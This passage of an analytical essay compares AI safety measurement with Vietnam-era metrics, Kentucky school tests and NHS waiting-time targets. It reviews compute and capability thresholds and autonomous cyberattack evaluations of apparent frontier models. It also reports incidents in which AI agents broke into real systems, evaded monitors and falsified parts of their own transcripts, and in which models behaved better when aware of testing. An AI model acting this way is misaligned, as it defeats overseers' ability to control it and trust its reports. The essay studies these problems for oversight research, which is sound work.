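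Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from a score, after the main training run. The simple formula above leaves out this training, including the many attempts a model writes for each problem. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that California's count includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. But even a complete count gives every operation the same weight, so a developer could use a small share of its compute to teach a model to hack, greatly increasing the danger while barely changing the total.

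The laws also don't count the computation a model uses after release. In April 2026 UK AISI tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and plotted the steps they completed against the tokens they used, up to 100 million per run for some models. Processing 100 million tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Adding this to the training total would barely change it, even if the model needed those tokens for the attack to succeed.

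### The case for a crude filter

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, at almost no cost. Capability tests require a finished or nearly finished model, which may already have done some damage. A model also can't lower its training compute by recognizing that it is being tested. If crossing the threshold mainly triggers a closer review, it is reasonable to accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

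This defense works best for the European law. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which the developer may contest. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary as algorithms and hardware improve.

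California officials have less power to correct a mistake. Goodwin (2025) explains that a state department must send the legislature recommended changes to the definitions every year. Officials could not themselves declare a model built with 5 × 10²⁵ operations a frontier model, even if it were obviously dangerous.

As training gets more efficient, a fixed compute threshold becomes more likely to miss dangerous models. Suppose that each year developers need half as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of capability. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, an eighth of the American threshold. Cheaper chips would meanwhile let developers use more operations to train ordinary models, so the same threshold can also catch more harmless ones.

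### From a stated danger to a decision

Companies' frontier safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capability rather than operation count. Google DeepMind's framework, first published in 2024, calls them critical capability levels and adds earlier alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after strengthening safeguards and testing the model again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, similarly commits the company not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

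OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how such a threshold works in practice. The danger was that attackers, or the model itself, could break into well-protected computer systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which puts a model at the top level, "Critical":

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
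- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition contains a number. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that the model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, but kept testing the model. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data. It therefore made a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome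 browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that broke out of the browser's protected area when someone opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to get that rating.

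Two days later OpenAI released the model. It monitored the model's reasoning and actions and restricted the most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough, based partly on another refusal score. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The capability threshold led OpenAI to demand safeguards, but the company still needed weaker measures to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

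There was also some contrary evidence about the monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI responded that these results came mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. Someone could reasonably disagree with that judgment, but OpenAI published the evidence and explained why it went ahead.

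It is also hard to tell how many of the precautions the threshold caused. Shortly before the August announcement, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and probably would have done so whatever Astra had scored. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties one step directly to the threshold. Once the company decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of the model with tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

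### When judgment replaces a test

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench could not show how far its abilities exceeded the benchmark. OpenAI replaced the score with stronger evidence that also relied more on judgment, because experts chose the targets and interpreted the results.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a more mixed result. In tests on real software and hardware, Astra did better than Sol at every level except the hardest.

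| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A cautious reader might call this model Critical, while a skeptical one might say that a model that fails every elite challenge can't yet do what the threshold describes. They would accept the same scores but disagree about what "hardened" means.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in testing its models' ability to do AI research and development. By early 2026 its models were passing most of its automated tests of this ability, so for Claude Opus 4.6 it relied heavily on the staff survey that METR criticized. The staff knew more about the model's work than any benchmark could show, but their employer wanted to release the model.

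OpenAI's judgment led to its strictest rating and delayed a product, while Anthropic's supported a reassuring conclusion. A company's judgment is usually more believable when it goes against the company's interests, but this rule is imperfect because calling a model dangerously good at hacking also advertises how powerful it is.

Some thresholds have no adequate test. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up in progress between model generations, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could occur before anyone noticed a model had crossed this line. The arithmetic is roughly right, since seven months at five times the normal speed is 35 months of progress. It adds that OpenAI hasn't defined "several months" or said how to compare one generation's improvement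 with another's, and that no outside evaluator checked this category for GPT-5.5.

The critic would instead have OpenAI halt once METR estimates, and an independent body confirms, that models can complete tasks that take people two months with a 50% success rate. This threshold would be easier to check, but it would turn a research indicator into a target with enormous sums of money attached. Measuring how long people take to complete two-month tasks is also slow and expensive.

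### Moving the line

Companies have also changed the rules as their models approached the thresholds. In 2023 OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Fortune (2025) reports that under OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were divided. Several praised OpenAI for publishing an updated framework at all, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not worked out how it would respond to a model rated Critical.

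It had to do so sixteen months later, when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI said that more capable models create risks during training and testing, so its safeguards had to start earlier. This is a good reason, and the security and monitoring rules OpenAI added in August were stricter than its previous ones.

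Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years and wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. Version 3.1 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) is organized around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. Commitments that relate to competitors are in an appendix, along with notes on the old safety levels. Anthropic had issued version 3.3 by May.

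In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI took the view that honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than "commitments that won't be followed in practice", but that whether the change would do good depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The drawback is that outsiders have to show that a long argument is wrong to dispute a risk report's rating of "low", whereas with a threshold they can simply point out that a company has crossed a line it set in public.

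A threshold written in 2023 was a guess about models that didn't exist yet. If the guess was bad, sticking to it would let the proxy displace the goal. But a company that revises its thresholds whenever a model approaches them loses most of the benefit of setting them in advance. It matters whether the new threshold is stricter or looser, and whether the company adopted it before or after seeing the results that made the old one inconvenient.

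Competition is one reason companies loosen their rules, so OpenAI has proposed that developers adopt shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Like training compute, perplexity is easy to measure and changes gradually. It is also an equally indirect measure of danger, because a model that predicts text slightly better is not necessarily better at hacking or more likely to attempt it. OpenAI has not yet said what the threshold should be.

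### A test that registered a real change

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, provides some of the best evidence that a capability test can still detect something important. Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from a security firm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In The Last Ones, the designers had left a weak route for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a model could not succeed just by finding the intended solution.

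UK AISI had three OpenAI models attempt a cyber test without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

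Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row. If its runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need at least a 78 percent chance of success for such a streak to happen even one time in twenty. Memorized answers are unlikely too, because the network was new and had no official solution. UK AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. In April, the best model had completed the easier network in only three of ten attempts.

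UK AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) specifies that they are relevant to the rating's condition about new attacks from start to finish. They provide much less evidence about finding unknown flaws in many real critical systems, where the main evidence is still OpenAI's own expert assessments.

A setup error weakened the test even on the condition about complete attacks. It gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, similar to what an intruder with a foothold would have. The result is therefore stronger evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. UK AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. A customer using the public version against a defended company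 would face both obstacles. UK AISI plans to test attacks from inside and outside the network separately next time.

None of these limits explains why Sol failed and both Astra models succeeded, since all three faced the same network. UK AISI acknowledges that Sol might have done better with more time, more tokens or different instructions, but the Astra models were clearly more capable under the test conditions.

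UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. Both Astra models now have a perfect score on it, so the success rate no longer distinguishes them. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed 64 percent less time and 61 percent less money than its predecessor, which matters to anyone estimating how many attackers could afford to use such a model.

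## How far the Vietnam comparison holds

The war suggests a general argument about AI safety, with five premises:

1. Nobody can observe the goal directly.
2. An indicator stands in for it.
3. Reward or permission depends on the indicator.
4. The indicator can improve without any progress toward the goal.
5. Outside checks are too weak to reveal this.

The conclusion is that reported progress will exceed real progress.

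Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the fourth premise is only that the indicator can mislead. People who want a better number will usually get it the easiest way. If the easiest way to raise a refusal score is to make the model safer, the score and safety will improve together. The argument therefore also requires that it be easier to raise the score without improving safety than by improving it. In Vietnam the misleading way was often easier, since recounting bodies took far less time than rebuilding a district.

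The table shows whether the premises hold for each of the three kinds of measure used in AI safety. For thresholds, "improving" means getting a more reassuring result, such as a model staying below a danger level.

| Premise | Benchmarks | Scorecards | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody can observe the goal | Mostly true: many harms are rare or hidden | Mostly true: outsiders see little of how a company works | Partly true: a model can demonstrate hacking skill, but not how much harm will follow |
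| 2. An indicator stands in for it | True: refusal and bias scores | True: letter grades | True: training operations or test results |
| 3. Reward or permission depends on it | Doubtful: companies seem to base releases on other evidence | Weak: mainly reputation is at stake | True: legal duties and release conditions depend on it |
| 4. It can improve without the goal | True: a lenient judge or a model that recognizes the test can raise a score | True: publishing a policy can raise a grade | True: a developer can stay just under a limit, or a company can move its own |
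| 5. Outside checks are too weak | Partly true: anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but not a company's internal tests | Mostly true: graders depend on what companies disclose | Varies: UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, but nobody outside has checked some thresholds |

The fourth premise has the most evidence behind it. A further example is WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which a low score is supposed to be reassuring. When researchers try to make a model "unlearn" this knowledge, a falling score suggests that they succeeded. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside models that had supposedly unlearned material from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

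The third premise is weakest for benchmarks and scorecards. But all five premises may come close to holding when a company turns a comparison into a public commitment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal called "world-class internal red-teaming". Anthropic wanted to stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers trying to get around its safeguards. It couldn't measure that directly, so it promised an internal method that would find at least as many serious weaknesses as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic assessed the result in its own report, declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October.

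The comparison was reasonable, and Anthropic had defined it almost eight months earlier. But a bounty that attracted fewer skilled people would have been easier to beat, and beating it doesn't show how the safeguards would fare against a government. The indicator could therefore have overstated progress, though there is no evidence that it did.

### Where AI safety differs from the war

AI researchers can often repeat a test, whereas nobody could fight Operation Attleboro again with a different method of counting. By repeating tests, outsiders discovered that different judges rate the same answers very differently. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, which MACV could hardly ever do.

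This advantage disappears when the model is no longer available. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they had about 1,300 transcripts but could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but this would help only if the relevant models and records still exist.

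AI safety also has no single chain of command. In 1967 MACV could make its officers defend an estimate of enemy strength that some of them privately rejected. No AI company can order a university, a rival or the British government to do the same. METR, for example, could publicly call Anthropic's evidence inadequate while agreeing that the risk was low.

Companies also face open criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One of Calvin's nine complaints was that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied at length, accepted that Anthropic had made mistakes in some of the nine cases, and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility. He also wrote that something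 would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day.

Criticism is a limited check, though. Reporters in Saigon also doubted the body count, but they couldn't count the bodies again. Calvin can compare two versions of a published policy, but can't repeat the private assessment that determines whether Anthropic's risk is "low". Competition gives a company a reason to expose a rival's weak tests, but also a reason to relax its own rules when it is falling behind.

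Other differences make the AI case harder. Commanders in Vietnam got repeated, painful feedback, and the Tet offensive forced them to revise their estimates during the war. An AI catastrophe might come without a smaller failure of the same kind first. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If that view is right, good results today could be accurate and still be weak evidence about the models that matter most.

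AI developers do get some warnings early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and another that UK AISI reported. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents gave developers real events to compare with their test results, but they are less informative about a model that would deliberately behave well until it had a better opportunity.

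An AI model being tested may also try to produce exactly the behavior its evaluators want. The Vietcong affected the body count by choosing when to fight, but they weren't trying to make American reports look good. When Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from zero to about 8 percent. Even if steering itself caused some of that rise, it was not safe to base a decision on the original rate of zero.

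### Whether better measures would have changed the war

On 18 December 1965, Johnson asked McNamara if he meant that no military action could guarantee victory. McNamara agreed, and added, "We have been too optimistic." This exchange, which opens Daddis's thesis, took place more than a year before the first hamlet grades and before most of the American troops had arrived. The two men with the most power over the war expanded it even though they already had a fairly accurate view of its prospects.

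The United States may have lost the Vietnam War because the North was willing to accept enormous casualties, because the South's government was weak, or because Johnson saw no politically acceptable way out. An accurate monthly report would not have directly changed any of these, which is a serious problem for the claim that bad measures lost the war.

The five-premise argument can withstand this objection because its conclusion is only that reported progress will exceed real progress. But people who cite Vietnam as a warning about AI usually mean the stronger claim that this gap will cause a disaster, and to support it they have to show that better information would change what someone does.

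The Hamlet Evaluation System also has defenders. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, urged American commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something similar. Bithorn, an Army major who had commanded a rifle company there, complained that the American-led coalition relied too heavily on counts of attacks started by insurgents. The number of these attacks in Helmand province seemed to fall around the peak of the American troop surge in 2010, but Bithorn argued that the insurgents had merely stopped making attacks that would bring them heavy losses. Hamlet grades at least reflected who collected taxes and whether the government's hamlet chief was there after dark.

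As evidence, Bithorn cites Thomas Thayer, who compiled the systems analysts' articles on the war. Thayer judged the system effective overall and thought that independent reports supported its findings. Bithorn also mentions a strong correlation between a hamlet's security and the Vietcong's ability to tax and recruit. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because Vietcong taxation helped determine a hamlet's grade. Komer, who ran the pacification program, admitted that the data allowed only indirect inferences about what villagers thought.

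Bithorn makes a good case that hamlet grades were more relevant than attack counts. This is consistent with the 1968 finding that villagers and advisers barely agreed on the overall grades, since a poor measure can be more useful than a precise one if it is more relevant. It is less clear that a hamlet system would have survived in Afghanistan. By Bithorn's own account, American officials dropped maps of governance and security progress by district from their reports, and they could have dropped hamlet grades too.

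Commanders would not have done better by trusting their impressions either. Daddis describes widespread optimism in the American mission in South Vietnam at the end of 1965, after an apparent victory in the Ia Drang valley and signs of political stability in Saigon. At about the same time, McNamara was telling Johnson nearly the opposite. Two years later, the CIA analysts' expectations misled them before Tet.

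Askonas points out that the North Vietnamese won without a sophisticated system for assessing their progress. Their victory suggests that better metrics are a poor substitute for a workable strategy. But one victory can't show that measurement is useless, particularly because the North had a clear aim and was willing to suffer terrible losses for it.

### A research team that changed course

Research can also drift toward whatever shows results. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts produce behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that the team had changed its priorities over the past year. It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately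 or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

Lindsey acknowledges that explaining a model's internal activity completely has proved difficult. Translating that activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this. This resembles the start of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and then neglect the rest.

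However, full explanation was never the final goal. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering would help explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of more powerful models. The team's new work serves the first two aims fairly directly, but an 18-month horizon puts the third at risk.

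Lindsey's reasons also concern safety more than ease of measurement. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needs to explain why its models have misbehaved. The Hugging Face investigation shows this need, since Henry found no mention of interpretability in either METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

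The older research also had a misleading score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025), explains the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few simpler parts. Researchers judged them by how accurately those parts could rebuild the original activity. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much error was acceptable or what reducing it made possible. It learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding unexpected features of a model, but mostly failed to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data.

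A simple calculation shows how far tractability should count. Suppose a full explanation would be worth ten times as much as a good monitor, but has a 5 percent chance of arriving in time, compared with 60 percent for the monitor. The expected values are

full explanation: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

monitor: 0.60 × 1 = 0.6

The monitor is the better choice, although at 7 percent the full explanation would be better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so sensible researchers could disagree. Tractability belongs in the calculation once, as the chance of success. The team would be biased if it also favored the monitor because its success would be easier to demonstrate.

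*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and a metric, "the metric one eats the other". It adds that tools which put internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports Google DeepMind's change but objects that the team has no good way to tell when a practical task has stopped tracking the real goal. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss any real deception.

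The text-translation tools face a similar danger because of how researchers train them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one copy of a model puts its internal activity into words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild but doesn't directly reward a true description. The researchers therefore tested the tool on a model they had deliberately misaligned, so they knew the right answer. AI agents with the tool investigated that model better than agents without it. The researchers also checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods.

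Whether Anthropic's change is sound priority-setting depends in large part on such checks. The team should also keep enough basic research going to notice if its tools are failing, and say what results would lead it to change course again. The proxy would be displacing the goal if, for example, Anthropic moved its remaining basic researchers to monitoring because the monitors caught 95 percent of planted misbehavior, even though investigators kept finding real cases the monitors had missed. So far the evidence suggests otherwise, since Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

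Other teams can also pursue what one team drops. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on practical interpretability and, on its *Reverse engineering* page, that 100 to 200 worked on the more ambitious kind. That balance may already be quite different if other teams have since followed Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

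## Separating measurement from reward, and checking by outsiders

An AI company's safety team works for the company that wants to release the model, just as the advisers who graded hamlets worked for the headquarters that was trying to pacify those hamlets. Two safeguards address this problem. One is separation, which means that the people who take a measurement neither gain nor lose from the result. The other is outside checking, which means that someone independent measures the same thing in another way. Either can exist without the other. A statistician on a fixed salary may have no stake in the clearance rate but still works inside the police force, while a company that reruns a rival's benchmark is independent but has an interest in finding a bad score.

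Separating measurement from reward has helped if people with no stake in the result produce more accurate figures than people with a stake. Outside checking has helped if it exposed an error and someone then made a better decision, or if people reported more honestly because they expected a check. If everyone ignores the error, the check has shown only that the number was wrong. Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence if both rely on the same informants.

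### Keeping hamlet scores out of officers' ratings

In 1967, the officer at province headquarters who reviewed an adviser's hamlet grades often also rated the adviser's performance. Pool and colleagues had advised MACV to keep the two roles separate before the grades became important enough to affect careers.

An order to ignore the score probably wouldn't have lasted, because a superior has to judge an officer by something. Pool and colleagues therefore recommended that provincial staff visit the districts regularly and learn enough to rate advisers from direct knowledge. They also thought headquarters could demand accuracy, as long as advisers didn't hear this as "a call to show progress rather than reality". Some provincial officers already gave advisers credit for filling in the form conscientiously, whatever grades it contained.

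This was sensible advice, but there is little evidence of whether it worked. Nobody compared advisers whose superiors used the scores with advisers whose superiors didn't. Separating measurement from reward also leaves much unsolved, because an adviser with nothing to gain can still misunderstand a village. The poor agreement between advisers and villagers suggests as much.

### Asking the villagers

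The Americans later surveyed villagers regularly through the Pacification Attitude Analysis System (PAAS). Vietnamese interviewers memorized the questions and wrote down the answers afterwards, so that the interview would feel more like a conversation. The contents list of the September report, Pacification Studies Group's *Pacification Attitude Analysis Systems* (1970), includes security, politics, development and television. There were also special questions about high prices and the government's economic performance. Unlike the hamlet grades, which recorded whether a program existed, these questions could reveal what people thought of it.

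South Vietnamese government inspectors did similar work. *Implementing the Village System*, a chapter on the war's last years, describes them entering villages incognito, without Americans, and questioning dozens or hundreds of people about a particular issue. The chapter treats their reports as crucial evidence that the government had failed to put down lasting roots, although the countryside looked calm. The hamlet ratings were above 90 percent for much of this period, so the interviews revealed an important weakness that the ratings missed.

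PAAS used a different method and different informants, but it was only partly an outside check because the group that ran it belonged to MACV's own pacification office. Villagers also had good reason to be careful with a stranger who asked about politics, since he might report to the government or the Vietcong. An interviewer who writes from memory will also lose some of what people said.

It is hard to find a major decision that followed from the surveys. Part of the reason may be that bombing planners could look up a score for almost every hamlet, while the surveys covered only a sample and had no data on most of them. Decades later, Dell and Querubin used the surveys to check their finding that bombing had strengthened the Vietcong.

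An outside estimate can also be lost even when it reaches the right people. In 1967 the CIA had its own estimate of enemy strength, but it agreed to a compromise figure with MACV instead of showing readers both estimates.

### Keeping local accounts beside the totals

Ben Connable, an analyst at the research organization RAND and a former Marine officer, blamed much of the trouble on adding local figures together. According to a review of his 2012 book *Embracing the Fog of War* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that commanders in Vietnam and Afghanistan chose the wrong things to count, counted them inconsistently and misread the totals.

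The reviewer goes further than Connable and argues that even perfect counts can mislead. More roadside bombs could mean that insurgents are making a last effort in one hamlet, but that they are settling in when the same rise happens in another. If bombs rise from two to six in the first hamlet and fall from six to two in the second, the total stays at eight and headquarters sees no change, although both places have changed a great deal.

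Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) describes Connable's alternative, contextual assessment. Each commander writes an account of the local situation and attaches whatever numbers matter there. Higher headquarters add their own assessments but also pass along the local ones. Someone in Washington who doubts a claim about the whole country can then read what people in a particular district wrote.

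One objection is that nobody has time to read it all. South Vietnam had 235 districts, so even two pages from each would come to 470 pages a month, and MACV was already failing to use the reports it had. Local accounts are also hard to compare, because one officer may call a district "fragile" when another would call it "improving".

A more serious problem is that commanders would be writing about their own results. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of military assessment from the research organization CNA, found that some commanders chose metrics and shaped assessments to fit their message. War on the Rocks similarly complains that officials in Afghanistan packaged subjective judgments with useful and irrelevant numbers. Commanders can slant prose at least as easily as a grade, and the slant is harder to detect. *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (Schroden, 2011) argued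 that assessment in Afghanistan was doing more harm than good, for reasons that went beyond the choice of metrics.

In ASIS International's *Measuring Effectiveness in Counterinsurgency* (2012), Connable warns that nobody can simplify and quantify this kind of assessment. The article notes that sending more troops to an area produces more incidents, even if security there is improving. It is more positive about using the price of a banana, which rises when roads become harder to use. The trader who sets that price has no interest in how the war looks. But a bad harvest can raise the price just as an ambush can, so someone still has to know the cause.

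By 2012 the coalition in Afghanistan had revised its assessment process, but that doesn't show that its decisions improved. Connable's proposal seems most useful in a smaller form, in which headquarters keeps the totals but also reads a few complete local accounts, chosen at random. For an AI benchmark, this would mean publishing a random selection of the model's answers along with the score.

### Kentucky's two tests

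Schools offer better evidence, because pupils in the same state can take two tests of the same subject, only one of which carries a reward. From 1992 Kentucky tested its pupils with the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Schools could earn cash awards if their scores rose enough and faced intervention if their scores fell. Samples of Kentucky's pupils also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carried no reward for the school.

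Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the two in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998). The table gives the gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely pupils' scores are spread.

| Subject and period | Gain on KIRIS (rewarded) | Gain on NAEP (not rewarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

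A gain of 0.76 would move an average pupil to about the 78th percentile of the pupils tested two years earlier. On the national test, reading hardly changed. If NAEP measured all the real learning in fourth-grade mathematics, the share of the KIRIS gain that came from something else was

1 − 0.17 / 0.61 ≈ 72 percent

This is probably a little high, since pupils may have learned things that only KIRIS tested. But the tests had a good deal in common, and differences in content are unlikely to explain gaps this large. Teachers apparently prepared pupils for KIRIS without making them much better at the subject.

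NAEP is hard to teach to, and teachers have little reason to try, because it tests a sample of pupils, gives each of them only some of the questions, and doesn't report scores for individual schools. This separates measurement from reward more strongly than having a neutral person mark the papers. A neutral marker would have stopped teachers from changing answers, but not from spending the year practicing the state test.

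The argument in Kentucky continued after the comparison. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reports that scores in the latest results rose in every subject at every level of school, and that the state education department was pleased with five years of progress. RAND later examined Texas's state test in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* and again found much larger gains than on NAEP.

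The unrewarded test had problems too. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the state had left some pupils with disabilities out of the 1998 test. Excluding weak readers raises the average even if no pupil reads better. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported, though a critic disputed this. If the researcher was right, the state's inflated scores in the early 1990s didn't rule out a real improvement later.

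### Waiting times in English hospitals

Rewarding a measured result is sometimes justified, although one might conclude otherwise from Kentucky. The English National Health Service (NHS) is an example. From about 2001 the government published hospitals' performance against waiting-time targets, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs, a policy critics called "targets and terror".

*What's Measured Is What Matters*, by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006), collects evidence of gaming in the NHS. Nine NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. The hospital shifted effort from unmeasured work to measured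 work, like the battalion that gives up village security to raise its body count.

The target for emergency departments was for patients to spend no more than four hours there. Bevan and Hood compared the hospitals' figures with independent surveys of patients, and this outside check also contradicted the figures.

| Patients who spent less than four hours | Hospitals' figures | Patient survey |
|---|---|---|
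| 2002–03 | 90% | 69% |
| 2004–05 | 96% | 77% |

The first official figure covers only most trusts, and patients may misremember how long they waited, but a gap of about 20 points is still hard to dismiss. More encouragingly, the survey figure improved by eight points and the official figure by six, so the hospitals seem to have exaggerated their level of performance but not their progress.

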